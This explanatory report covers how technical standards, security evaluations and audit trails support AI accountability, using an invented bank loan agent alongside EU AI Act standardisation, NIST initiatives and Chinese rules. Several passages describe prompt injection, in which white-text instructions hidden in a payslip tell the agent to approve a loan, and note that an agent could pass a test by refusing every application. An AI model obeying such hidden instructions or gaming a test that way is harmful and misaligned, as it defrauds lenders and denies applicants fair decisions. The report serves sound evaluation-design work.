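# Technical Standards, Transparent Security Evaluations and Audit Trails in National AI Governance

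## What are AI standards, security evaluations and audit trails, and how do they depend on each other?

Governments and companies use technical standards, security evaluations and audit trails to make artificial intelligence (AI) accountable. Here, an organisation is accountable when outsiders can establish whether it met its obligations and can make it bear the consequences if it did not. A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods precisely enough for someone to check compliance. A security evaluation tests how well an AI system resists attack, or how much it could help an attacker. An audit trail is a set of records from which another party can reconstruct what happened in a system and who authorised it. Food and aviation regulators relied on limits, tests and inspection records long before governments began to regulate AI.

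The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comment on AI accountability in April 2023 and received more than 1,400 replies. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) presents accountability as a chain in which documentation, disclosure and access support independent evaluations, which then feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. On this view, publishing information and running tests do not amount to accountability until somebody can act on the results.

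### A bank and its loan agent

Take a bank that uses an AI agent to assess applications for personal loans. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, usually by operating other software. This one reads the application form and the payslips that the applicant uploads, fetches a credit report, and then approves the loan, refuses it or passes it to a loan officer. The bank is invented but the use is ordinary. The US bank regulator OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, puts credit decisions first in the list of activities that its new framework for bank examiners covers. (The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of autumn 2026.)

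The agent contains a model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Here it is a large language model that the bank licenses from a developer. The system is the model together with everything around it: the bank's instructions, its lending rules, the connection to the credit bureau, and the screen on which loan officers see the result. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction. Recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, describes models as essential components that become systems only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission reasons from this that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it will usually have an interface. The boundary is not always clear, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews the competing definitions and proposes new ones, partly because laws attach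 different duties to models and systems. The distinction matters to the bank because a model that behaved well in its developer's laboratory may behave differently once it can read payslips and release money, and when something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in what the bank built around it.

The law also has to establish who would be at fault. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If the bank buys a finished loan agent, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank licenses only the model and builds the agent itself, it is both the provider and the deployer of the system, since "putting into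 service" includes supply for one's own use. The model's developer remains the provider of the model.

### The terms, applied to the bank

Standards bodies publish both requirements and guidelines. Requirements use "shall" and "shall not", while guidelines use "should" or "may" and do not amount to a compliance regime (NTIA, *Role of Standards*, 2024). A requirement for the loan agent might be that it shall not follow instructions in documents an applicant uploads. For a tester to use it, the requirement would need to include a method for checking this and a maximum failure rate.

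In the security evaluation, a tester takes a genuine-looking payslip and adds, in white text on a white background, a sentence telling the agent to approve the loan. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The tester submits many such payslips with different wording and counts how often the agent follows the instruction. Other tests would check whether an applicant can get the agent to disclose another customer's data.

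An audit is broader than an evaluation. Someone who did not do the work examines whether an organisation or a system meets stated criteria, and may read internal documents and interview staff as well as look at test results. Banks already separate these jobs. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, developers test a model and validators assess its reliability and limits. Internal audit then judges whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, generally without repeating either task. An outside auditor can judge an AI developer's practices in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "auditing" for third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies.

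A log is an automatically produced, time-ordered record of events in a system, where an event is any change in the system or its circumstances that the log may have to record. People often use "log" and "audit trail" interchangeably, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, treats them as synonyms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them separately, which is a useful distinction. Its glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, while one of its definitions of an *audit trail* requires the record to be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around an operation. For example, a log might record that loan application 7731 was refused at 14:02. To reconstruct that decision, an investigator also needs the model version, the payslip, the lending rules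 in force at the time and the name of the person who approved those rules. Some of this information is in other documents, which the audit trail has to link to.

Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine which person or program may do what with a model, its settings or its records. It applies to AI agents as well as staff. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank might document before deploying an agent under the OCC framework, including who or what may invoke the agent, which data and systems it may reach and which actions it could take. Examiners may treat broad permissions as part of the attack surface, because an attacker who gains control of an agent can do whatever the agent can do.

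### From requirement to consequence

Suppose a woman applies for a loan in March. The agent refuses her within a minute, and she complains to the banking supervisor that her income was above the bank's published minimum of 3,000 a month.

A year earlier, the bank had adopted a standard that required the agent to resist manipulated documents, read payslips accurately and keep logs. An evaluator tested the agent against those requirements before release, and it passed. Since then the system has logged an entry for every application. The entry for hers shows that the agent correctly read her income as 3,400 and compared it with a minimum of 4,000. An earlier entry shows that somebody raised the minimum two days before, from the account of a named employee in the credit department. The change request linked to that entry has no approval. The supervisor can now conclude that the model worked correctly,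 that its developer is not at fault, and that the bank let an employee change a lending rule without permission.

The supervisor relied on several earlier arrangements. The log contained the old and new minimum because the standard required the system to record changes to settings. It contained a person's name because access control gave each employee a separate account. The supervisor could read the log because someone had already decided to give supervisors access.

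The evaluation was of limited help because the evaluator had passed an agent with a minimum income of 3,000, and the agent that refused the woman had a different minimum. An evaluation result covers the system as it stood on the day of the test, so anyone who relies on it later needs records of what has changed since. Under the AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. It is doubtful whether a higher income limit would qualify, but replacing the model underneath the agent is much more likely to. Nobody could argue either case without a record of versions and settings.

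Audit trails can also show where evaluations and standards need to improve. Suppose the log shows loan officers repeatedly overturning refusals of self-employed applicants, whose income documents look nothing like the payslips in the test. The evaluator then needs to add such documents to the test, and the standard may need a new requirement.

What happens to the bank depends on who uses the record. NTIA's *Using Accountability Inputs* (2024) names liability rules, regulatory enforcement and market initiatives as the main routes to accountability. The applicant might use the entries in a lawsuit, or the supervisor might order the bank to reopen every case the agent decided in those two days. A market route would need an organization that grades or certifies loan agents, and buyers who care about the grade.

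### When a link is missing

Without a standard, a test has no pass mark. An evaluator who submits 500 doctored payslips and finds that the agent obeys the hidden instruction in six of them has measured a failure rate of 1.2 per cent. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the size of the loans, how many applicants would try the trick and whether a human checks approvals before the money leaves, and somebody has to weigh those factors and set a limit. Technical bodies often decline to set one. NTIA observed that they hesitate to settle disputes about policy and values and may not be equipped to do so, so a standard may describe how to measure a risk without fixing the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Such a standard remains useful over time, but compliance with it does not show that the bank has managed the risk acceptably. NTIA concluded that separate legal or regulatory requirements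 have to set the norm and compel adherence. Audits also need standards. The accounting firm PwC told the agency that without an accepted body of standards behind it, the word "audit" does not convey how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings provide.

Banks in late 2026 are close to this position. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their April guidance, calling it novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC framework of 4 November does address it, with components on testing, documentation and auditability. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework sets no enforceable requirements, although a bank's existing legal obligations still apply. In Europe, the AI Act classes the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then delayed the associated duties,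 until 2 December 2027 according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

The opposite gap is a requirement that nobody tests for, which leaves the public unable to tell whether it is being met. A Massachusetts lending case comes close to the invented bank. Fair-lending law applied to Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who could borrow and at what price. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the company never tested those models for disparate impact, which means worse results for a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. One input was the average loan default rate at the borrower's college or university. According to the office, its use made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to incur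 a penalty. The office also alleges that Earnest sent inaccurate refusal notices, which kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness. The company paid $2.5 million, agreed to drop the variable and must report regularly on its compliance. The settlement resolved these allegations without a court finding, and the missing test concerned fairness, not security. Still, although the law applied, someone had to measure how the models were treating people before the lender, its applicants or the state could know.

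Even complete records can fail if access to them is poorly controlled. Suppose the vendor of the loan agent keeps the logs on its own servers, and the contract gives neither the bank nor the supervisor a right to inspect them. The refused applicant is then no better off than if the system had recorded nothing, and no authority can hold anyone to account. Loose control over who can write to the log does as much damage, because the employee who raised the income minimum could delete the entry that shows it. If a dozen people share one administrator password, the log will show which account was used but not who used it. The log also cannot be open to everyone, because it contains every applicant's salary and debts.

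### Brundage's triad

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* (June 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that governing the most capable AI systems requires standards for safety and security, incentives for the leading developers to follow them, and evidence that they do.

Brundage uses "standards" more broadly than "technical standards". He means a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as "safe and secure enough", which could exist without a standards body having codified it, for instance because parts of it are hard to state precisely. He also notes that a published technical standard can have little effect when it is behind a paywall and few people read it. He says evidence comes from companies' own disclosures, external assessment and whistleblower protection, which makes an absence of complaints somewhat informative. External assessment ranges from tests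 through the ordinary product interface to full audits with access to training data and internal documents. Security evaluations and audit trails both belong under evidence, though he does not list the logs of deployed systems. He focuses on the company that develops the model, whereas in the loan example most of the useful evidence arises at the bank.

Standards, evaluations and audit trails do not by themselves supply incentives, the remaining part of the triad. A bank can have a copy of the standard, a poor test result and a full log of wrongful refusals, and still change nothing if it faces no consequences. Brundage prefers a US federal law that fines companies for violating specified standards. He would add other sources of pressure, such as insurance premiums, procurement rules and investors' due diligence, partly so that the outcome does not depend on a single captured institution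 and partly because companies fear different things. He acknowledges that the triad leaves things out, including technical safety solutions and the sharing of incident reports.

His proposal would also have the law encourage honest reporting of mistakes. If a bank is fined for each failure in its loan agent's log and gains nothing by disclosing one, it has a reason to log less.

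## What does a technical standard for an AI system have to specify?

The bank's standard required its loan agent to resist manipulated documents. An evaluator could not test this requirement as written, because it does not specify which manipulations count or how often the agent may fail. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is no more specific. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article gives no metrics or acceptability thresholds.

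The gap is deliberate. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that EU product laws set only "essential requirements", the results a product has to achieve, and leave the technical detail mostly to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, products that meet it have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that they satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. In practice, the meaning of "appropriate" therefore depends heavily on what the standards specify.

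### Four kinds of standard

AI standards fall into four broad kinds: vocabularies, management processes, measurement methods and product requirements. Certification, in which an outside body confirms that an organisation or product meets a standard, means something different for each kind.

Vocabulary standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, from the two main international standards organisations, defines basic AI terms such as "machine learning", and later standards copy its definitions. Without an agreed vocabulary, two laboratories could both call a system robust after measuring different things. Tamponi and colleagues note that in computer vision, "robustness" has meant anything from plain performance on unseen test images to resistance to deliberate attack. Definitions also affect how a tester classifies an attack. *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*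 (prEN 18282), a May 2026 draft from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives instructions straight to the system, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are inside data that the system processes later. Instructions in white text on a payslip seem indirect, but the loan applicant who uploads the payslip is also the person dealing with the loan agent. Nobody can certify the agent to a vocabulary standard, because definitions set no requirements for it to meet.

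Management standards set out how an organisation should run its work. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems for AI in general. CEN's EN 18286, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is narrower. Formal voting on it closed in June 2026. The October 2025 draft requires a provider to identify the legal requirements that apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. Other clauses cover staff competence, design, verification, data, suppliers, changes to systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The draft defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations.

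The European Commission asked for EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains more fully that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects individuals. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it may lose a few hundred euros in interest, while the applicant may lose much more.

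A certificate for EN 18286 would show that an auditor found these procedures in place for the systems it covers. The provider decides which systems those are, so a buyer should check that the loan agent is one of them. The certificate would not show how well the agent resists a doctored payslip. The draft lets providers show compliance through harmonised standards, other standards or their own technical solutions, so two vendors could hold the same certificate after testing against quite different attacks.

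Measurement standards describe how to obtain a result that others can repeat. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, sets out ways to measure how well machine learning systems classify things. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a broader framework, which the agency plans to offer to the international AI standards committee. It treats evaluation broadly, as determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which the tester measures defined characteristics by a specified and repeatable procedure. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, and validation whether it suits its intended use. The loan agent might pass verification because it reads payslips as specified, then fail validation because many of the bank's applicants are self-employed and have no payslips. If a laboratory follows a measurement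 standard, a buyer has reason to trust its figure of, say, 1.2 per cent, but the standard does not settle whether that figure is good enough.

Product requirements apply most directly to the AI system itself. The draft prEN 18282 covers attacks on training data, pre-trained components and confidentiality, as well as model flaws and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. It groups its measures by whether they prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control an attack, and has separate clauses on testing and acceptance criteria. The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use alternatives if it justifies them in its technical documentation. The draft leaves ordinary IT security to other standards.

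*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, contains 13 principles that cover AI systems from design to disposal. Some provisions are easy to check. For example, developers must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and release cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model components they supply, so that recipients can confirm the files are genuine. Others are much looser. Developers and operators must ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the provision doesn't specify which attacks or what failure rate is tolerable. If a product standard's requirements are precise, certification can provide a good deal of information about the version the assessor examined. The bank would learn mainly that the assessor was satisfied if the certificate rested on the "withstand" provision.

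### The ten areas the Commission asked for

The Commission requested standards in ten areas. A JRC brief describes what the standards in each area should contain, though it gives its authors' views rather than an official position.

| Area | What the standard should specify, according to JRC |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How to find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and show by testing that the measures work |
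| Data governance and quality | How to choose and justify measures of data quality, including representativeness and bias |
| Record keeping | A minimum set of information to log, and how to plan and test the logging |
| Transparency | What deployers need to know about a system's capabilities, limits and risks |
| Human oversight | How to select oversight measures and test whether they prevent harm |
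| Accuracy | How to choose metrics and thresholds, measure reliably and report the results |
| Robustness | The conditions under which to test resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Cybersecurity | Security objectives, and how to verify them through testing |
| Quality management | How a provider organises compliance, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | How to check a system against the Act, and what competence the assessors need |

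The request does not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, but JRC expects the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such a model, as the loan agent does. JRC also notes that a document containing only recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity, so these standards need requirements precise enough to verify.

### The parts of a checkable requirement

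A requirement needs to specify its scope, the object to test, the assumed threat, a threshold, a test method, the evidence to keep and the events that trigger a retest. If any of these seven parts is missing, two laboratories may reach different verdicts on the same loan agent.

The scope defines which systems and uses the requirement covers. Protection against deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car, an example from Tamponi and colleagues, but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

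Testers can easily choose the wrong object to test. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess a system's security but tests only the model, and so misses the infrastructure around it. A test of the loan agent has to cover the whole system, including the software that extracts text from payslips and the agent's permission to approve loans. The permission matters because a model that follows a hidden instruction can do little damage if it cannot approve anything.

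A standard has to describe the threat by stating what must stay stable and what might disturb it, which Tamponi and colleagues call "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For security, it also has to state what the attacker knows, because an applicant who has seen the bank's instructions to the agent can write a much more convincing hidden sentence than one who is guessing. prEN 18282 has a separate clause on attacker knowledge.

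The threshold and the test method have to be compatible, because an AI system may give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that reproducibility should therefore mean stable measurements rather than identical outputs. They suggest that standards require confidence intervals for safety-relevant measurements, and that laboratories report how much their results vary across runs and hardware configurations. They also propose that providers publish which functions the evaluation covers and which interactions nobody has tested yet, with a plan and schedule for extending the coverage.

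Existing standards are weakest on retesting. The ETSI baseline recommends but does not require that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and it does not define "major". Bisconti and Galisai want providers to write down a decision rule before any update happens. ETSI (2026) takes another approach in TS 104 008, a specification for automated and ongoing conformity assessment, on the grounds that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

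### From "appropriate" to 1 per cent

Suppose a committee for consumer lending has to turn Article 15's "appropriate" level of cybersecurity into something a laboratory can check. It might write this:

> Fewer than 1 per cent of attacks from attack set A shall succeed against the loan agent, at 95 per cent confidence. Each attack is a payslip with a hidden instruction. It succeeds if the agent approves an application that it does not approve when the instruction is removed. The attacker knows the published lending rules but not the agent's internal instructions. The laboratory shall test the complete agent, in the configuration intended for release, with 299 attacks drawn independently and at random from the set. None of these attacks may succeed. The provider shall keep the payslips, the outputs, the version numbers and the results of every earlier attempt at the test. It shall repeat the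 test before releasing any change to the model, the instructions, the document reader or the agent's permissions.

The number 299 follows from the threshold and the confidence level. Let *p* be the probability that an attack drawn at random from the set succeeds. The agent resists one such attack with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, it resists all *n* attacks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

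The committee wants to avoid passing an agent whose true rate is 1 per cent or more. The hardest such agent to catch has a rate of exactly 1 per cent, since a worse one would fail more often. It gets through *n* trials without a single successful attack with probability 0.99ⁿ, and 95 per cent confidence means that this may happen at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because the logarithm of 0.99 is negative, gives

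*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

The number of trials must be whole, so the laboratory needs 299. An agent with a success rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass 5.004 per cent of the time with 298 trials and 4.95 per cent of the time with 299. To show that the rate is below a stricter limit of 0.1 per cent at the same confidence, the laboratory would need 2,995 trials without a success.

The 95 per cent describes how often the test catches bad agents. The chance that an agent which has passed is below the limit may differ, because it also depends on how good untested agents generally are.

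The test would also fail many good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would fail about 78 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent would still fail about a quarter of the time. The committee could reduce these failures by allowing one successful attack in 473 trials or two in 628, which would give the same protection against bad agents.

A provider that fails may be tempted to try again without changing anything. An agent at exactly 1 per cent has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, so the clause requires the provider to keep the results of every attempt. A workable standard would also have to specify what the provider must change before trying again.

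### What the clause leaves out

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the laboratory draws them from the whole set. If a tester writes ten payslips and makes 299 versions of them by changing names and fonts, the agent may treat all versions of the same payslip alike, and the test then provides little more information than ten independent trials would. The clause therefore depends on a good description of attack set A, including how often each type of attack appears in it.

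Its threshold is also an average. Suppose the set contains 1,000 payslips, of which five fool the agent every time and the rest never do. The true rate is 0.5 per cent, well within the limit, yet an applicant who finds one of the five can use it on every application and share it with friends. Real attackers reuse successful attacks and adapt the others, so a random draw from a fixed set understates what a determined attacker can achieve.

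The clause does not cover attacks outside the set, such as forged payslips without hidden text, attempts to extract another customer's data, or the use of a stolen administrator password. It also counts a fraudulent loan of €500 the same as one of €50,000.

An agent could even pass by refusing every application, because no hidden instruction would then succeed. The standard would also need an accuracy requirement, with a separate test on applications from honest applicants.

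The mathematics does not show that 1 per cent is the right limit. If 200 applicants a month try the trick, an agent at the limit would approve about two of them, and the committee still has to judge whether that is "appropriate".

### Does AI change too fast for fixed thresholds?

Many specialists think it is too early to write numbers like these into standards. NIST left specific methods out of the main text of its planned standard because the field is changing too fast, and it warns that evaluation results are probabilistic and valid only for a time. Bisconti and Galisai call evaluation practices immature because models can often score well on benchmarks by matching surface patterns, and a small shift in the data can cause a large drop in performance. A precise threshold on a poor test could do harm, since providers would tune their systems to pass it and buyers would trust the result.

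Bisconti and Galisai nevertheless defend standards, and propose dividing the work between general standards and sector profiles. The general standards would specify the families of tests, the process and the form of the evidence. Each sector's profile would set thresholds, so that a hospital and a railway could use the same robustness tests with different limits. Where nobody yet knows a sensible threshold, a standard could require a staged release, in which the provider gradually gives more users access and watches for early signs of harm.

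The loan clause supports much of this reply. The 299-trial calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, so it will apply equally to later models. The rules about which system to test and what records to keep should also last. The attack set, however, will go out of date. A low success rate for two-year-old attacks is little evidence of how the agent would handle current ones, so the set needs a version number and an expiry date. A committee that replaces the set should also reconsider the 1 per cent figure, because an agent with the same rate against harder attacks is a better agent.

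Someone has to write the sector profiles. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, European standardisation usually avoids hard normative questions, although work on more task-specific documents is under way for computer vision and language. The benchmarks and measurement methods in Article 15(2) offer a second route, but the paper treats them as specific to accuracy. If no profile appears, each provider chooses its own threshold. JRC would then expect the provider to show that its choice is appropriate, which at least gives an assessor something to challenge. Two banks could still defend different limits, such as 1 and 5 per cent, and a buyer comparing their certificates would not see the difference.

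The attack set also has to be quick to revise. The Commission adopted its request for standards in May 2023, and prEN 18282 is due to be published in January 2027. An attack set that took as long to replace would be out of date for most of its life. Tamponi and colleagues suggest keeping methods and benchmarks in a repository outside the standards, where providers can propose additions and share what they have learned. Experts could then update the attack set without amending the clause. Because providers have an interest in easy tests, someone independent should decide what goes in.

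On balance, the objection is a good reason to put dates on thresholds and revise them, but a weak reason to have none where testers can count failures, such as wrongly approved loans. The objection is stronger for properties that depend on context, such as a system's potential for manipulation. As Bisconti and Galisai say, these need to be tested in realistic scenarios instead of being reduced to a single score.

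### Finding out whether a standard works

A standard can be precise, up to date and widely used and still fail to achieve its goal, such as reducing fraud. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Julia Lane (2026), an emerita professor at New York University, describes how one might test whether a standard works. She found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, partly because people often treat publication as the goal. Her approach comes from the evaluation of social and development programmes, and nobody has yet applied it to AI standards.

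It begins with a theory of change, an explicit account of how the standard should achieve its goal. For the loan clause, the committee's expertise and existing research are the inputs, drafting is the activity and the published text is the output. The main outcome is adoption by lenders, since the standard has no effect unless they use it, and the goal is fewer fraudulent loans. Lane suggests measuring adoption through purchases and downloads, citations, surveys and checks on whether published documents follow the standard.

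The evaluator then has to estimate what would have happened without the standard, or with a different one. Suppose that in the year after some lenders adopt the clause, their fraudulent loan approvals fall from 40 to 25 per 100,000 applications. Over the same year, approvals at lenders that did not adopt it fall from 40 to 30, because model developers have made their models harder to fool. Ten of the 15 fewer approvals at the adopting lenders would probably have happened anyway, so the standard's estimated effect is a reduction of five per 100,000. Economists call this method difference in differences.

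Even that figure could mislead. Adoption is usually voluntary in the United States, so the lenders that adopt the standard may be more careful ones whose fraud was already falling faster. They may have adopted several standards at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. The measure can also be wrong. For instance, adopters that improve their logs may detect frauds they used to miss, which would make the standard look worse than it is. And a result from consumer lending may not carry over to hospitals.

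Lane recommends collecting baseline data before the intervention starts, because evaluators can rarely reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards. The AI Act's duties for credit-scoring systems apply from December 2027, so European lenders and their supervisors have about a year left to record one.

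## Who writes the standards, and what makes companies follow them?

European lenders have that year partly because the standards were late. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By then, CEN and CENELEC had published only one of the standards the Commission requested to support those duties, and the EU had postponed the date.

In Europe, a law requires companies to comply, and a private committee defines what compliance involves. The United States leaves much more of both jobs to industry. In China, the internet regulator guides the country's standards committee.

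### From request to presumption of conformity

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent its first request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and issued an amended version in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries.

JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials have registered with JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every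 draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body during a public enquiry. JTC 21 normally revises the draft in response, and the national members then hold a formal vote on the final text.

The Commission next decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC to check, for instance, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests are reproducible. The presumption of conformity begins when the citation appears. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

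Harmonised standards are voluntary. A vendor could show in another way that its agent's cybersecurity is "appropriate", but it would have to persuade the authorities that its method was good enough, while a competitor that followed a cited standard would be presumed to comply. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* observes that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to show compliance with EU product safety law. The pressure to follow a standard comes from the law behind it, so it is weak until that law applies.

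Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Skipping the vote

By October 2025 several drafts were badly behind. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved what they called an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would receive them for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, comments from the enquiry would be left for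 the next version.

Suppose a consumer group points out during an enquiry that a draft sets no limit on how often a system may fail when payslips contain hidden instructions. On the normal route, JTC 21 could fix this before the vote, but on the fast route CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a limit, and vendors could rely on it until a revision appeared. CEN-CENELEC defended the decision by saying that it was temporary and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. The delay in publishing standards was also a problem, because without a standard each provider has to decide for itself what the Act requires.

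EN 18286, the quality management standard, went to a formal vote instead of taking the shortcut, and the national members approved it, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) from Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act.

The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October. The citation came almost three years and five months after the original request.

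It is less clear which articles the presumption covers. EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the systems themselves. But the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman treats Article 17 as a duty for which a suitable standard could also give a presumption. Either way, a vendor that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its loan agent resists attack, because that falls under Article 15 and the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

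### The postponed deadline

Most of the other standards were further behind. In July 2026, according to Danish Standards, the drafts on cybersecurity, risk management and logging were still in public enquiry, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development.

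The EU responded by changing the law to delay the high-risk duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation's official text. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products such as toys or lifts that have their own EU safety laws. Recital 2 of *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists the late standards and member states' delays in setting up their own supervision and conformity assessment among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

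Under the new dates, stand-alone systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that launches its loan agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements as long as it doesn't substantially modify the agent. It would have a reason to launch early and then put off major improvements, including ones that make the agent safer.

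### Voluntary standards in the United States

NIST cannot make AI companies follow its work. It gives standards bodies "zero drafts", such as the one on AI testing, as starting points, and members of those bodies can rewrite or drop them. The European Commission, by contrast, supplies no draft but can refuse to cite the finished standard.

In February 2026 the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched a programme for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands of work: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols that let agents work together, and advancing research on agents' security and identity. CAISI asked for public input on agent security by 9 March, and another part of NIST sought comments by 2 April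 on how to identify agents and authorise what they do.

Both topics matter for a loan agent that can release money, but the initiative doesn't require banks to adopt the results. NIST presents standards mainly as a way to speed up the adoption of agents, and warns that a lack of confidence in them could leave the market fragmented. A voluntary standard gains force when somebody with leverage relies on it. For example, a government department might write it into a contract, or a court might use it to judge whether a company was careless.

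### Regulator-led standards in China

China's Standardisation Law divides national standards into mandatory ones, which companies must follow, and recommended ones, which the state encourages them to use. For AI-generated content, a regulation requires labels, and a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to display them and what to write into a file's metadata. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. A company that departs from a mandatory standard is already in breach, so no presumption of conformity is needed. A recommended standard can have almost as much influence if officials use it to decide whether to approve a service.

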